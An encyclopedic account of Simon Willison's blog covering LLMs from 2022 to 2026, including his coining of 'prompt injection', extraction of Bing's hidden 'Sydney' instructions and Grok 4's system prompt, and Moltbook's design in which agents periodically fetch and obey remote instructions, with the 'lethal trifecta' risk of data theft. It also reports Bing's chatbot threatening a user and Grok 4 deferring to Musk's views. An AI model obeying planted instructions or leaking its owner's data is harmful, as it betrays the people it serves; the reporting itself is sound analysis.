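# Simon Willison's blog as a running record of large language models, 2022 to 2026

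## What the blog is and how it is written

Simon Willison's Weblog is the personal site of a British programmer who has published on it since 12 June 2002. Since 2023 its main subject has been large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and produce text, including code, in reply to a prompt. Willison posts on most days. Every post is dated, so a reader can look up what one experienced programmer thought of the technology in any month since mid-2022.

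Willison started the blog during his first year of computer science at the University of Bath. *Twenty years of my blog* (Willison, 2022) records 107 posts in the first month, many of them links to other people's blogs with a comment attached. In 2003 he took a work placement at a newspaper in Lawrence, Kansas, where he and Adrian Holovaty wrote the publishing software that grew into Django, a Python toolkit for building websites. Over the next few years he blogged about web standards, login systems and databases, and about his data journalism at the Guardian, where in 2009 readers helped to review tens of thousands of pages of MPs' expense claims. He and his wife, Natalie Downe, then founded a start-up, Lanyrd, and sold it to the ticketing company Eventbrite. The blog was almost inactive for nearly seven years until he revived it in October 2017. A month later he released Datasette, an open-source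 tool for exploring and publishing data, which he still called his "number-one focus" in June 2022.

Willison published his first post about LLMs on 31 May 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released. In *A Datasette tutorial written by GPT-3*, Willison (2022) asked OpenAI's GPT-3 for a step-by-step introduction to Datasette and kept pressing the generate button until it produced no more paragraphs. He was impressed, but warned readers to fact-check everything the model produced. He published a general guide to GPT-3 on 5 June. *2022 in projects and blogging* also lists a first look at the image generator DALL-E and a July piece on using GPT-3 to explain code. In September he gave the name "prompt injection" to an attack that plants instructions in text an LLM will read, so that the model follows them. LLMs were still a sideline on the blog, which had covered a Twitter bot that reported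 Covid levels in sewage a few weeks before the GPT-3 tutorial.

### The Bing post

The blog reached a much wider public with *Bing* (Willison, 2023), posted on 15 February 2023. Microsoft had announced a week earlier that its search engine, Bing, would include a chatbot built on an OpenAI model, and people on the waiting list were starting to get access. The post collected what they were finding. Dmitri Brereton had checked Microsoft's launch demo and found invented figures in a comparison of two clothing companies' accounts. A Reddit user who asked where the new Avatar film was showing was told repeatedly that the year was 2022, then that their phone might have a virus, and was finally offered a button to apologise. Several people had extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions, which included its codename, Sydney, and a rule against revealing it. One of them, Marvin von Hagen, asked the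 chatbot for its honest opinion of him. The reply described him as a potential threat and included the sentence "I will not harm you unless you harm me first", which Willison used as his title.

Willison was still on the waiting list, so all of this came from screenshots rather than his own testing. Some were so odd that he asked whether they were fake. He accepted them on circumstantial evidence: they resembled one another, the Reddit account looked genuine, and Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, had seen the same behaviour.

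He also offered a theory, which he labelled as such, that Microsoft had perhaps relied on written instructions and skipped a step OpenAI had used for ChatGPT, training the model on human judgements of its answers. Nine days later, Willison (2023) reported in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* that, according to the Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin, his team had not foreseen how the model would behave after many turns of rude or strange messages. It lost track of who had said what and began predicting the user's next line. Parakhin had also mentioned that the team "iterated on prompts a lot", which fits Willison's theory but does not show that Microsoft had skipped the training. By then Microsoft had limited conversations to five messages, and Willison, who now had access, thought the product "really good".

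The post spent a full day at the top of Hacker News, a link-sharing site widely read by programmers, and then Elon Musk tweeted a link to it. *Analytics* (Willison, 2023) reports 959,000 unique visitors within two days, including 721,000 from Twitter and 49,500 from Hacker News. *What Happens When Elon Musk Tweets A Link To Your Service* (Fischer, 2023) confirms the Hacker News ranking and the tweet from the perspective of EthicalAds, an advertising network used on the blog. The attention also led to Willison's first live television interview.

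### The formats

The Bing post is an entry, meaning a titled, full-length article. In recent years Willison has published eight to ten entries a month. Every December he adds a long review of the year in LLMs. The review had grown to 26 sections by *2025* (Willison, 2025), which he sent to newsletter subscribers.

Link posts, which point to somebody else's page and add commentary, are far more numerous. Willison (2024) calls them "blogmarks" in *My approach to running a link blog* and dates the first to November 2003. A quotation post contains only a passage in someone else's words. Willison (2023) used one on 23 March to record that Bing's chatbot was wrongly reporting that Google had shut down its rival chatbot, Bard. The claim traced back to a false answer from Bard itself, which was based on a joke on Hacker News.

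Willison added notes to the blog on 26 March 2025, as a format for the short thoughts he used to post on Twitter. He had put off the change because it touched so many parts of the site, until he gave the blog's source code to Google's LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro and got back a 13-step plan. The job took about 45 minutes and altered 18 files. In a note on 24 September 2026, for example, he wrote that coding agents, programs in which an LLM writes code, runs it and corrects it in a loop, "make software engineering even harder", because getting the most from them takes so much discipline and knowledge.

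A TIL ("today I learned") is a short how-to, often written in under ten minutes, that Willison publishes on a companion site he started in April 2020. *February 2023* (Willison, 2023) now includes, among that month's posts, a TIL on how to run nanoGPT, a small program for training language models, on a MacBook "to generate terrible Shakespeare".

That TIL appears on the blog because of beats, one-line items that record what Willison has done elsewhere. *Adding TILs, releases, museums, tools and research to my blog* (Willison, 2026) introduced them on 20 February 2026 with five types: software releases, TILs, visits to small museums, web tools and AI-generated research projects. Willison built most of the feature in one morning with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The monthly archive page *July 2025* (Willison, 2025) includes a beat for 16 July that records version 0.15 of llm-mistral,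 which connects Willison's own command-line tool, LLM, to models from the French company Mistral. It appears next to a link post on Mistral's new audio models. Willison imported years of old activity when he launched beats, so the archive now contains lines, including this one, that were not on the blog at the time.

Willison also began publishing guides in February 2026. A guide is a set of chapters that he revises over time, whereas he normally leaves an entry unchanged. Willison (2026) started the first guide, *Agentic Engineering Patterns*, on 23 February to collect working practices for coding agents. The archive lists six guide chapters for that month, eight for March, one for April and none from May to November.

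### The rules for a link post

In December 2024, Willison described how he writes link posts. An upgrade in April 2024 had let them include images, links and longer quotations, and he had become more ambitious with them. He names the people who made what he links to, if he can find out who they are, and gives anyone he has linked to three or more times their own tag. He tries to add something useful even to people who read the source, such as the reason a long essay is worth reading or a link to the exact lines of code. He quotes liberally and likes to include a detail that proves he read past the first paragraph, which he describes as a way of keeping himself honest.

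Willison wants a post to be useful even to someone who never clicks the link, partly because web pages disappear and his summary may outlast them. He also does not want to take readers away from the original author. He calls balancing these two aims "slightly tricky" and gives no rule for doing it.

A post of 24 November 2026, preserved in Willison's *Blogmarks that use markdown*, illustrates the rules. It is about an article by Mark Humphries, a history professor, on how OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra identified the maker of an anonymous 1808 sketchbook in Yale's Beinecke Library. The first sentence names Humphries. A quotation then gives the main result: the model needed 22 minutes and little prompting, and it correctly predicted that a little-known source in a paper archive would prove its hypothesis.

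Willison then adds a link to the digitised sketchbook and retraces the inference. Astra had found a diary that mentions a visit by the vicomte de Chabot five days before the date the sketchbook gives for a nearby river, and suggested that Chabot's travel journal, available only by order from Cleveland State University, might settle the question. That detail shows he read the piece. He also asks whether historians are due for "Deep Blue", his term for the gloom that skilled people feel when AI can do their work. He answers with a second quotation from Humphries, who says the crisis will come but will be milder than the one in mathematics, because historians keep reinterpreting the past rather than seeking one final truth. The post gives readers the claim, the reasoning behind it and a link to the evidence in a few paragraphs, but Willison did not check the attribution himself and relies on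 Humphries's account.

When Willison writes about a new model, he usually adds a test of his own. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra a week earlier, he quoted the company's announcement in one sentence and then worked out that the model cost 80% of its predecessor's price. He asked it to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, as he does with every notable model, and set the results beside those of earlier models. He also had it animate a giant robot stomping around New York, and judged the result worse than what he had got from Anthropic's and Google's models.

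### Publishing early

This pace depends on a low bar for finishing. Willison's main advice to other bloggers is to "hit publish while you are still actively unhappy" with the text, because the alternative is a folder of drafts and nothing published. He argues that readers cannot see how far a piece falls short of what its author had in mind.

Readers can see some of the blog's mistakes. In the Bing post, Willison at first repeated a complaint that Microsoft's demo had described a cordless vacuum cleaner as having a cord. He later added an apology because a corded version exists. In his traffic analysis two days later, he put the visitors from Hacker News at 18% of those from Twitter. His figures give about 7%, and 18% matches the figure for visitors with no referring site. Neither mistake matters much, and he corrected the first publicly, but a reader who wants a number from the blog should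 look at the data Willison puts beside it.

### From database to inbox

The free newsletter goes out about once a week and is a straight copy of the blog. Django's editing screens save each post to the site's database, where the one on the sketchbook is number 9762 among the link posts. As Willison explains in *About me*, he backs the database up as plain files on GitHub, a site for hosting code, and loads those into a public copy that runs on Datasette. A page of JavaScript on Observable, a service for interactive notebooks, then takes recent posts from that copy and lays them out as an issue. Substack, the company that sends the newsletter, offers no way for a program to submit the text, so Willison pastes the result into Substack's editor by hand. The issue with the 2025 review held two entries, five links, six quotations, one TIL and two notes.

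In May 2025 Willison offered anyone who sponsored him for $10 a month a digest of the month's most important developments, under the slogan "pay me to send you less". He had never liked charging for his writing, or business models that would reward him for publishing less of it. The blog remains free, and sponsors pay for his selection, which takes about ten minutes to read. The October 2026 issue covered AI-made video games, software vulnerabilities, new models and the tools he was using. Non-sponsors get each issue a month late. Willison occasionally posts parts of the digest to the blog, as he did in August 2026 when he published its section on open letters about AI development as a note.

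### Who writes the words

Willison writes often about LLMs, and readers have accused him of using them to write the blog. Its em dashes add to the suspicion because many people now take them as a sign of machine writing, but a line of the blog's code has been turning spaced hyphens into em dashes since at least 2015.

Willison (2026) published a policy on 1 March 2026 that any text on his blog expressing an opinion or using "I" is his own. LLMs proofread his posts and may also update his software's documentation or draft its introductory page. He edits out any rationale they give, such as a claim that a design makes the code easier to maintain, because the model has made it up.

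The policy covers only opinions, so much of the site falls outside it. Claude drafts the image descriptions for blind readers, and Willison usually edits them lightly. The research projects that appear as beats are AI-generated, as he says openly, and LLMs wrote most of the code behind the web tools. Readers have to rely on his word that the entries, link posts and notes follow the policy.

### How much he writes

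Beats make the blog's output hard to count. In May 2024 Willison's search page showed 329 items for 2022 and 610 for 2023. By late November 2026 it showed 779 and 1,012 for the same years, almost entirely because he had since imported releases, TILs and other activity. The monthly archives for 2024, 2025 and 2026 list each type of item separately, so beats can be left out of the count for those years. The middle column below excludes both beats and newsletter issues, which repeat the blog.

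| Year | Posts without beats | Search page total, with beats |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 329 | 779 |
| 2023 | 610 | 1,012 |
| 2024 | 1,145 | 1,567 |
| 2025 | 1,044 | 1,543 |
| 2026, to late November | 660 | 1,221 |

Willison published 99 posts in July 2025, a busy month, and 85 in August, an ordinary one. His posting peaked in 2024, when he posted every day. In *Ending a year long posting streak*, Willison (2025) admitted that this had taken time from his other projects and that he felt a small panic when he had published nothing and it was nearly 4pm in California, which is midnight in the blog's time zone.

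The blog shifted toward AI as its volume grew. In May 2024 "ai" was the fourth most common tag, behind Quora, Python and JavaScript; by November 2026 it was first, with 2,342 items. The fall in posts since 2024 has come mostly from link posts, which went from 795 that year to 589 in 2025 and 306 in the first eleven months of 2026. Entries stayed above their 2024 total of 90, with 119 in 2025 and 98 in the same eleven months of 2026. Readers looking for what other people published about LLMs in a given week will therefore find less in 2026 than in 2024.

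## The blog as a historical record: the coding agents of November 2025

Willison now says that coding agents became reliable enough for daily use in November 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. He wrote about both models within about a day of their release but did not notice the change. He came to see that November as a turning point over the following months, so the date of each post matters to anyone who uses the blog as a history of LLMs.

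### The posts from that month

At the end of 2024, Willison wrote in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024* (Willison, 2024) that agents had not really happened yet. By the following autumn he was using them. The newsletter *Trying out Gemini 3 Pro with audio transcription* (Willison, 2025) reprints a note of 11 November 2025, two days before his first post on GPT-5.1. He had upgraded 35 Datasette plugins so far and was handing the repetitive work to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. At one point he had six terminal windows open, each running the same instructions on a different plugin.

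Willison's GPT-5.1 post of 13 November is mostly about technical options, such as a setting that turns off the model's step-by-step reasoning. He tested only its drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, which he thought was worse than GPT-5's. On 19 November he covered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version for coding agents. He noted that OpenAI's score for it on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, was 0.7 percentage points above that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. He then had the model draw more pelicans, but did not mention trying it on his own code.

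He tested Opus 4.5 much harder. Anthropic gave him a preview the weekend before the release, and he used it in Claude Code to prepare a new version of sqlite-utils, one of his open-source tools. In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, Willison (2025) credits the model with most of the work in 20 sets of changes to 39 files over two days. When the preview ended at 8pm on Sunday, with a few issues still open, he went back to Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's September model, and "kept on working at the same pace". On 24 November, the day of the release, he called Opus 4.5 "clearly an excellent new model" but could not say with confidence that he had found a meaningful difference between the two in his tasks.

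He attributed this mainly to his own tests. He used to keep a collection of tasks just beyond the best models, but the models had solved them one by one and he had not found replacements. He wished companies would announce each new model with a prompt that the previous one had failed.

A weekend on one project is weak evidence that the two models were equally good. Sonnet worked only on the end of a job that Opus had mostly done, and a programmer who knows the code well can make up for a model's mistakes without losing much time. The post is better evidence that the improvement was hard to see, even for an experienced user with early access. Some people were more certain that Opus was better. *Claude Opus 4.5 is the best model available*, a review on the forum LessWrong, credits Willison for some of its details and says there are few tasks for which anyone would choose another model.

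### How November became a turning point

In his review of 2025, published on 31 December, Willison called the quiet release of Claude Code in February the most important event of the year. None of the review's sections is about November. He mentions Opus 4.5 mainly in a section on programming by phone, where he says that in the past month he had grown confident enough in it to take on much harder work on his phone, including code for his serious projects.

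He traced that confidence to two experiments. He had used Codex with GPT-5.2 to translate a program for reading web pages from Python to JavaScript, which took four and a half hours. He then used Claude Code on his iPhone to translate a small JavaScript engine from C to Python, and the result mostly worked. In both cases the agent could check its work against many existing tests. He had not chosen his weekend work with sqlite-utils to take advantage of such tests.

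The review also reproduces a chart from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. It shows the length of the programming tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Opus 4.5 reached nearly five hours, while the best models of 2024 reached less than 30 minutes. METR found that this length was doubling about every seven months. A steady rise could still carry coding agents past the point where they become useful, but it does not show that they reached that point in November.

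Four days after the review, on 4 January, Willison (2026) wrote that November felt like "an inflection point", when small improvements suddenly let models solve much harder coding problems. He named Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, although the latter came out in December. In later accounts he named GPT-5.1 instead.

Over the next two months he collected similar reports from other people. The writer Paul Ford wrote in the New York Times that Claude Code "suddenly got much better" in November. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy dated the change to December. Chris Ashworth, who makes software for running theatre shows and had been sceptical for two years, took a few days to build a lighting program for an audience of three people. These accounts describe a change that winter, though they differ on the month. Willison gathered them under the tag "november-2025-inflection", so readers can't tell from them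 how many programmers tried the same tools and noticed nothing.

In May, Willison (2026) gave a five-minute talk at PyCon, a conference for Python programmers, called *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*. He said it "took a little while" for the importance of November to become clear. His explanation was that OpenAI and Anthropic had spent most of 2025 training their models on problems where a computer can check the answer, and the results had now shown up in their coding agents. He was also less impressed with his own holiday projects. He called the JavaScript engine buggy, slow and insecure, said nobody had needed it, and admitted to a short bout of "LLM psychosis" in which he had started too many wildly ambitious projects.

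Willison says in the talk that the title of best model changed hands five times in November, but he lists five models in order, which makes only four changes.

Willison repeated this account in a conference talk on 25 September, which he published two days later as *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (Willison, 2026). He said that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were incremental improvements, but that with them coding agents stopped making frequent errors and became dependable enough for everyday work. Developers discovered this while experimenting over the December holidays.

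### Three inflection points

In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, written on the first anniversary of Opus 4.5, Willison (2026) calls November 2025 the first of three turning points. He writes that Opus 4.5 was the first model with which Claude Code generally got things right by default. Before that, he had corrected Claude Code so often that he did not use it as his everyday tool. He also quotes Anthropic's launch claim that tasks nearly impossible for Sonnet 4.5 were now within reach, and says it "held up".

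In the anniversary post, Willison does not mention the Sunday evening when Sonnet 4.5 kept up. His 2025 review also says that he had been using the web version of Claude Code almost daily since October. That can be consistent with the anniversary post, because until late November he mostly used his phone for small tools and kept production code for his laptop. Still, the anniversary post makes the change look more sudden than his writing at the time does. His belief that the agents had become reliable is based on months of later use and on memory.

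The second turning point came in June and July 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and what Willison calls "Fable class" models. Given a clear goal and the right tools, these models can solve a problem by brute force. In his first example, he asked Fable to help fix a display fault in the Safari browser, and it built its own screenshot tool and a small logging server to investigate. In the second, he gave Opus 5.5 and then Fable 5.2 access to five microphones in a room full of boxes, and they traced an annoying beep to within about 40 centimetres.

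The third, in September and October, was in 3D modelling and game development. In August Fable 5 had built him a raccoon heist game that played badly. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra made a better one, but it became dull after 90 seconds. He used this in his September talk to reassure the audience that people still had a role in designing games. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 three days before the talk, and in October he told it to make his strategy game "a LOT more fun". It spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing the game, which he then found deeply entertaining. People at two conferences have since shown him games that he thought worthwhile. This is the weakest evidence of the three, since it depends largely on his own taste and covers only two months.

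Willison is undecided about whether Fable 5.2, released two weeks before the post, marks a fourth inflection point. In three weeks he had published three new versions of Datasette and five of his command-line tool, LLM. A year earlier, he had taken about six weeks to start calling Opus 4.5 part of an inflection point.

### The pelican test

The drawings in nearly all of these posts come from the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG is an image written as code, so a model that produces only text can draw one. Willison first used the prompt in October 2024 as a joke. Pelicans and bicycles are both hard to draw, a pelican is the wrong shape to ride a bicycle, and he doubted that the training data contained anything similar.

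Because Willison keeps using the same prompt, readers can compare two years of models at a glance. While preparing a talk in 2025, he noticed that better models tended to draw better pelicans, which he cannot explain. Readers can also compare costs. According to the organiser's summary of that talk, *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, one drawing cost 88 cents with OpenAI's o1-pro and about 4.5 cents with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test sometimes exposes a fault, as in September 2026, when Claude Sonnet 5.5, on its highest setting, used $1.28 of reasoning without producing a picture.

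Willison's pelican test is a poor measure of whether a model can do a day's programming. Gemini 3 drew the best pelican of November 2025, in his view, and GPT-5.1 drew a worse one than its predecessor, though he now associates that month with a leap in coding. In April 2026 Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a Chinese model small enough to run on his laptop, drew a better pelican than Claude Opus 4.7. He took this to mean that the test had "firmly exceeded its limits as a useful benchmark". In September he called it "probably the world's stupidest benchmark". He usually generates only one drawing for each setting, so luck also affects the results.

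On 18 November 2025, to make his pelican test harder, Willison introduced a longer prompt that asked for a California brown pelican in breeding plumage, with visible feathers and a correctly shaped bicycle frame. He said he would use it from then on, and did so for Opus 4.5 six days later, but he was still using the short prompt for new models in November 2026.

### What the laboratories did

AI companies knew about the test. A pelican on a bicycle appeared briefly in Google's main conference presentation in May 2025, and OpenAI invited Willison to talk about the test in a video for the GPT-5 launch. Readers often asked whether the companies were training for it. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (Willison, 2025), he argued that they would get caught, because he would test other animals on other vehicles and see whether the drawings were worse. He also joked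 that he hoped to trick several companies into cheating until one gave him a really good pelican. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI denied that the company trained on SVG art.

In February 2026 Jeff Dean of Google promoted Gemini 3.1 Pro with a video of an animated pelican on a bicycle. The video also showed a frog on a penny-farthing and a giraffe driving a tiny car, which suggests that Google had worked on this kind of drawing in general. Willison wrote that October that Google was the only company he knew of whose staff had invested in SVG specifically.

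In the most careful check, *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) combined eight animals with six vehicles and had seven models draw each of the 48 combinations three times. Another model then scored the 1,008 images. If companies had trained for the test, pelicans on bicycles should have scored unusually well, but they ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations.

Because pelicans on bicycles may simply be hard to draw, Castillo also adjusted for difficulty and estimated how far each company's model beat the average on pelicans, on bicycles and on the two together. Only one of the 21 results, Gemini 3.5 Flash's advantage on bicycles, was statistically significant at the usual threshold, and chance alone would produce about one. This method compares companies with one another, so it would miss training that all seven had done equally. Willison (2026) called the study excellent and far more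 diligent than his own spot checks. *Pelican-bicycle alternatives* (2026), a gallery that Tom Gally paid for and Claude Fable 5.1 built, has 30 similar prompts. Gally has run the first ten on models from both 2025 and 2026.

The table below shortens Willison's descriptions of four drawings from the original prompt.

| Model | Date | Bicycle | Pelican |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | Four spokes per wheel | More upright than in the drawing without reasoning |
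| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Wrong frame, something like an egg on the handlebars | Cute, but facing backwards |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Good frame | Legs in the right place, pouch slightly out of line, odd little fingers |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | Unusual but workable, with a fish in the basket | Elegant sailor hat and possibly a monocle |

The improvement is large, though the comparison slightly favours Fable 5.2 because Willison picked the best of its four drawings. His standards have also risen. In November 2025 he thought the Opus 4.5 pelican "looks pretty good", but in the September 2026 talk he captioned an Opus 4.5 pelican "pretty terrible" and compared it to a duck. Late-2026 models are better at other pictures too. In *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models*, Willison (2026) describes a general advance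 in visual design and uses Gemini 4 Neon to make a poster about kākāpō, a rare New Zealand parrot.

### Checking the dates

The date on a post is usually the day Willison published it. One exception is a post about the theory that phones listen to people to choose advertisements, which he made on 26 April 2025 from his old comments on Lobsters, a discussion site for programmers. He dated it 2 September 2024, when he wrote the comments, so the date shows when he made the argument rather than when it appeared on the blog. He explained the backdating in a separate post and encouraged other bloggers to do the same.

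Tags are less reliable as evidence of what he thought at the time. A tool on the site lets him search for old posts and tag them in bulk, and in July 2025 he added "system-prompts" to 41 posts at once. The GPT-5.1 post of 13 November now has the tag "november-2025-inflection", though he had not yet had that idea when he wrote it. A reader who finds the post through the tag could easily think he had already recognised the turning point.

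Guides change after publication, so a quotation from one needs the date the reader saw it. In ordinary posts, Willison marks corrections and later news as updates, but he also makes small edits without saying so. His post on Gemini 4 Carbon has an update about a game in which a pelican cycles around Google's campus. One copy of the post credits a tweet to "Sundar Pichai" and another copy credits it to "Google CEO Sundar Pichai", with nothing to mark the change.

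Readers can use Willison's public backup on GitHub, which keeps dated versions of each file, to check whether he has made larger changes to a post. They can open the history of the file that contains the post and compare the version saved soon after publication with the current one. GitHub highlights the lines that differ. The history can also show when a backdated post first entered the database.

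The backup misses anything Willison changed between two saves, and he controls it. The newsletter offers a second check because subscribers keep their own copies. For example, the blog version of the September talk has a paragraph about developers trying coding agents over the December holidays that is missing from the newsletter version. Willison either cut it from the newsletter or added it to the blog later.

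### What the tags cover

On 11 November 2026 the blog's front page showed 2,021 posts tagged "llms". Willison had tagged 355 posts "anthropic" and 48 with the tag for that company's Mythos and Fable models, which it first announced in April. The number of posts tagged as new model releases rose from 192 in April to 242 in November, although retagging may account for some of the increase.

These numbers reflect the interests of a programmer who tries out new models and builds software with them. By the end of 2025 he had tagged 89 posts with the pelican test, more than the 67 he had written that year about AI in China. He admitted missing several important Chinese releases, including GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1.

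The 2025 review is lopsided in the same way. It has separate sections on coding agents, command-line tools, programming by phone and the 110 small web tools Willison had built that year, but none on schools, medicine, employment or copyright. He nearly left out the environmental effects of AI because he was not sure there was anything new to report. He also warned that he might be missing a growing problem with slop, AI-generated content that nobody asked for, because he does not use Facebook and filters the rest of his social media carefully.

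## How journalists use the blog: Moltbook, Grok 4 and the word slop

Some journalists quote Willison's blog directly, while others read a post and then call him. The quotations from his interviews about the social network Moltbook and the chatbot Grok 4 were blunter than his posts. Reporters who worked only from the blog sometimes kept his reasoning, but others took little more than a title.

### Moltbook

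In January 2026 Moltbook was a new social network where AI agents posted and people could only watch. It was built for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can handle its owner's email, calendar and messages. On 30 January, Willison (2026) explained in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* that an owner signed up an assistant by sending it a link to a page of instructions, which it followed to install some files and register an account. The instructions also told it to fetch another page from the site about every four hours and do what that page said. Willison wrote that users therefore had to hope the site's owner stayed honest and nobody hacked the site. Moltbook listed 32,912 agents at the time.

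Willison had great fun browsing Moltbook. He dismissed many posts as "the expected science fiction slop", in which agents wrote about their own consciousness. But he also found plenty of useful information, such as one assistant's guide to controlling an Android phone over the internet. In his favourite post, an assistant wrote that its output went wrong whenever it tried to explain the PlayStation 2's disc protection. Willison thought it had probably run into Anthropic's content filter.

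Willison ended by warning that OpenClaw had what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send data out. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the assistant hand over its owner's data. He had not been brave enough to install it, but one user's assistant had already bought a car by negotiating with dealers over email, and he expected people to take bigger and bigger risks until something terrible happened. The most promising defence he knew of was CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, but ten months after its publication he had not seen a convincing working version.

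Cade Metz of the New York Times read the post and contacted Willison. By 2 February the Times had published *A Social Network for A.I. Bots Only. No Humans Allowed*, and Willison had blogged about his part in it. From the post, Metz kept the science fiction, the Android phone and the point that people clearly want such assistants. He also included a general warning that people could coax the bots into malicious behaviour. The passage about Willison left out the four-hourly instructions, the lethal trifecta and his decision not to install OpenClaw. It added his explanation that chatbots imitate the dystopian novels in their training data, and his suspicion that some owners were telling their bots to post misleading chatter.

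Willison was harsher in his Times interview than on the blog, where the title of his post was much more favorable. He told Metz, "Most of it is complete slop", and was pleased to see the line in print.

Before publication, Metz emailed Willison some bullet points to check. One said that the bots' science-fiction talk had "intrigued" him. Willison replied that this was inaccurate, because he had seen the same thing in earlier projects, and suggested "entertained", which the Times used. The paper also sent a photographer to his home for an hour, a first for him.

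Some reporters worked only from the post and did not call Willison. *Moltbook, a social network where AI agents hang together* (Ma, 2026) appeared in Fortune a day after the post and used Willison's title in its headline, softened with "may be". Ma quoted Willison from the blog and explained the security risks at length, mostly through a warning from the security company Palo Alto Networks. Two days later, a Fortune (2026) profile of Moltbook's creator, Matt Schlicht, quoted only the title. The profile placed it after the sentence "To some, this looks like the dawn of a new era", although Willison had made no such claim.

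Other reporting supported his suspicion that people were behind some of the chatter. Huamani (2026) found in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that some humans appeared to be posing as AI on the site. Andrej Karpathy had called Moltbook an incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing", but according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, the screenshots he quoted were fake.

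### Grok 4

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Within a day, Jeremy Howard and other users of X, Musk's social network, noticed that the chatbot sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison paid $22.50 for a month's subscription to check. Willison (2025) reports in *Grok* that he asked the chatbot which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict and told it to answer in one word. On his first attempt, Grok looked up Musk's opinions before answering.

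Grok 4 displays its reasoning, so he could follow the steps. It first wrote that it had no personal opinions but that a search might help with a controversial question. It then searched the web for Musk's stance on the conflict and X for his posts mentioning Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. It wrote that Musk's view "could provide context, given his influence". The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 tweets, and Grok answered "Israel".

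To find the cause, Willison asked Grok for its system prompt, the standing instructions that xAI gives the chatbot, and Grok repeated it. The prompt called for sources from all sides on controversial questions. Neither the prompt nor the instructions for the search tool mentioned Musk. A model can misreport its own instructions, but Willison doubted that xAI was hiding anything, because the prompt allowed Grok to reveal its guidelines to anyone who asked.

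Willison's best guess was that Grok could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, so it searched for Musk's views when asked for its opinion. He tried the question again with "who should one support" in place of "who do you support", and Grok gave a long answer despite the one-word limit, with a table of arguments for each side. When another user asked the original question, Grok searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine". Willison warned that the same prompt can give different results and concluded that there was "a good chance this behavior is unintended".

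On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation. It added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. xAI's explanation fits the reasoning Willison recorded, though the company had an interest in calling the behaviour an accident.

Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press emailed Willison within about a day of the post. They talked by phone for eight and a half minutes, and the story was out the same day, as Willison (2025) noted on his link blog. O'Brien reported that Willison had reproduced the search. He also quoted Grok's reasoning from Willison's video and Willison's comment that it was "extraordinary". Willison told O'Brien that he would need more transparency before building software on Grok, a point that was not in the post.

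O'Brien's AP article left out the system prompt and Willison's guess about the cause. It included a similar explanation from Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, who thought Grok was treating a question about its own opinion as a question about what xAI's leaders believed. An Ars Technica article, *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views*, followed Willison's post more closely, including his prompt, the price of his subscription, Grok's searches and his view that the behaviour was probably unintended.

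The finding did not depend on Willison. Gizmodo credited Howard and presented Willison as having replicated the result. According to eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, when reporters at the news agency AFP asked Grok whether people should colonise Mars, it began by looking up Musk's posts on the subject. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* reports that TechCrunch got similar results with questions on immigration and abortion. Willison contributed a detailed public record of one run and an early explanation that xAI largely confirmed.

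### How "slop" spread

Willison helped popularise the word "slop" but did not invent it. O'Toole's *Word* (2024), a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, cites the phrase "AI-generated slop" in a January 2024 Rolling Stone article by Robert Evans. One Man and His Blog's *An unstoppable tide of server-generated slop* (2024) quotes an X user's complaint that every Google search now began with "a wall of LLM slop".

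On 6 May 2024 another X user, @deepfates, wrote that "slop" was becoming the term for unwanted AI content, as "spam" had become the term for unwanted email. Willison (2024) quoted the tweet on his blog the next day, and on 8 May he wrote his own entry, *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (Willison, 2024). He argued that the word was perfect for anything "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it", but that not all AI-generated content was slop. His example was a Microsoft travel guide that recommended the Ottawa Food Bank to tourists. He thought it rude to share AI output that nobody had reviewed, and suggested "don't publish slop" as a minimum rule. He also proposed "slom" for spam made with AI.

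The Guardian quoted Willison 11 days later in *Spam, junk … slop?* (2024) and called him "one of the early proponents" of the term "slop". He said he hoped the name would make it clear that publishing unreviewed AI content was bad behaviour, as "spam" had done for unwanted marketing. The print version, by Hern and Milmo (2024), was headlined *Slop is the new spam*.

The New York Times followed on 11 June with an article that the Star reprinted as *First came ‘spam’. Now, with AI, we’ve got ‘slop’* (2024). It traces the word to the reaction against AI art generators in 2022 and mentions its use on 4chan, Hacker News and YouTube. When the Times asked Willison about his role, he replied by email, "I think I might actually have been quite late to the party!" Xataka On's *The Internet Brought Us ‘Spam.’ AI Is Bringing Us 'Slop'* nonetheless credits him as "the developer who coined the term" and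 quotes what he told the Guardian.

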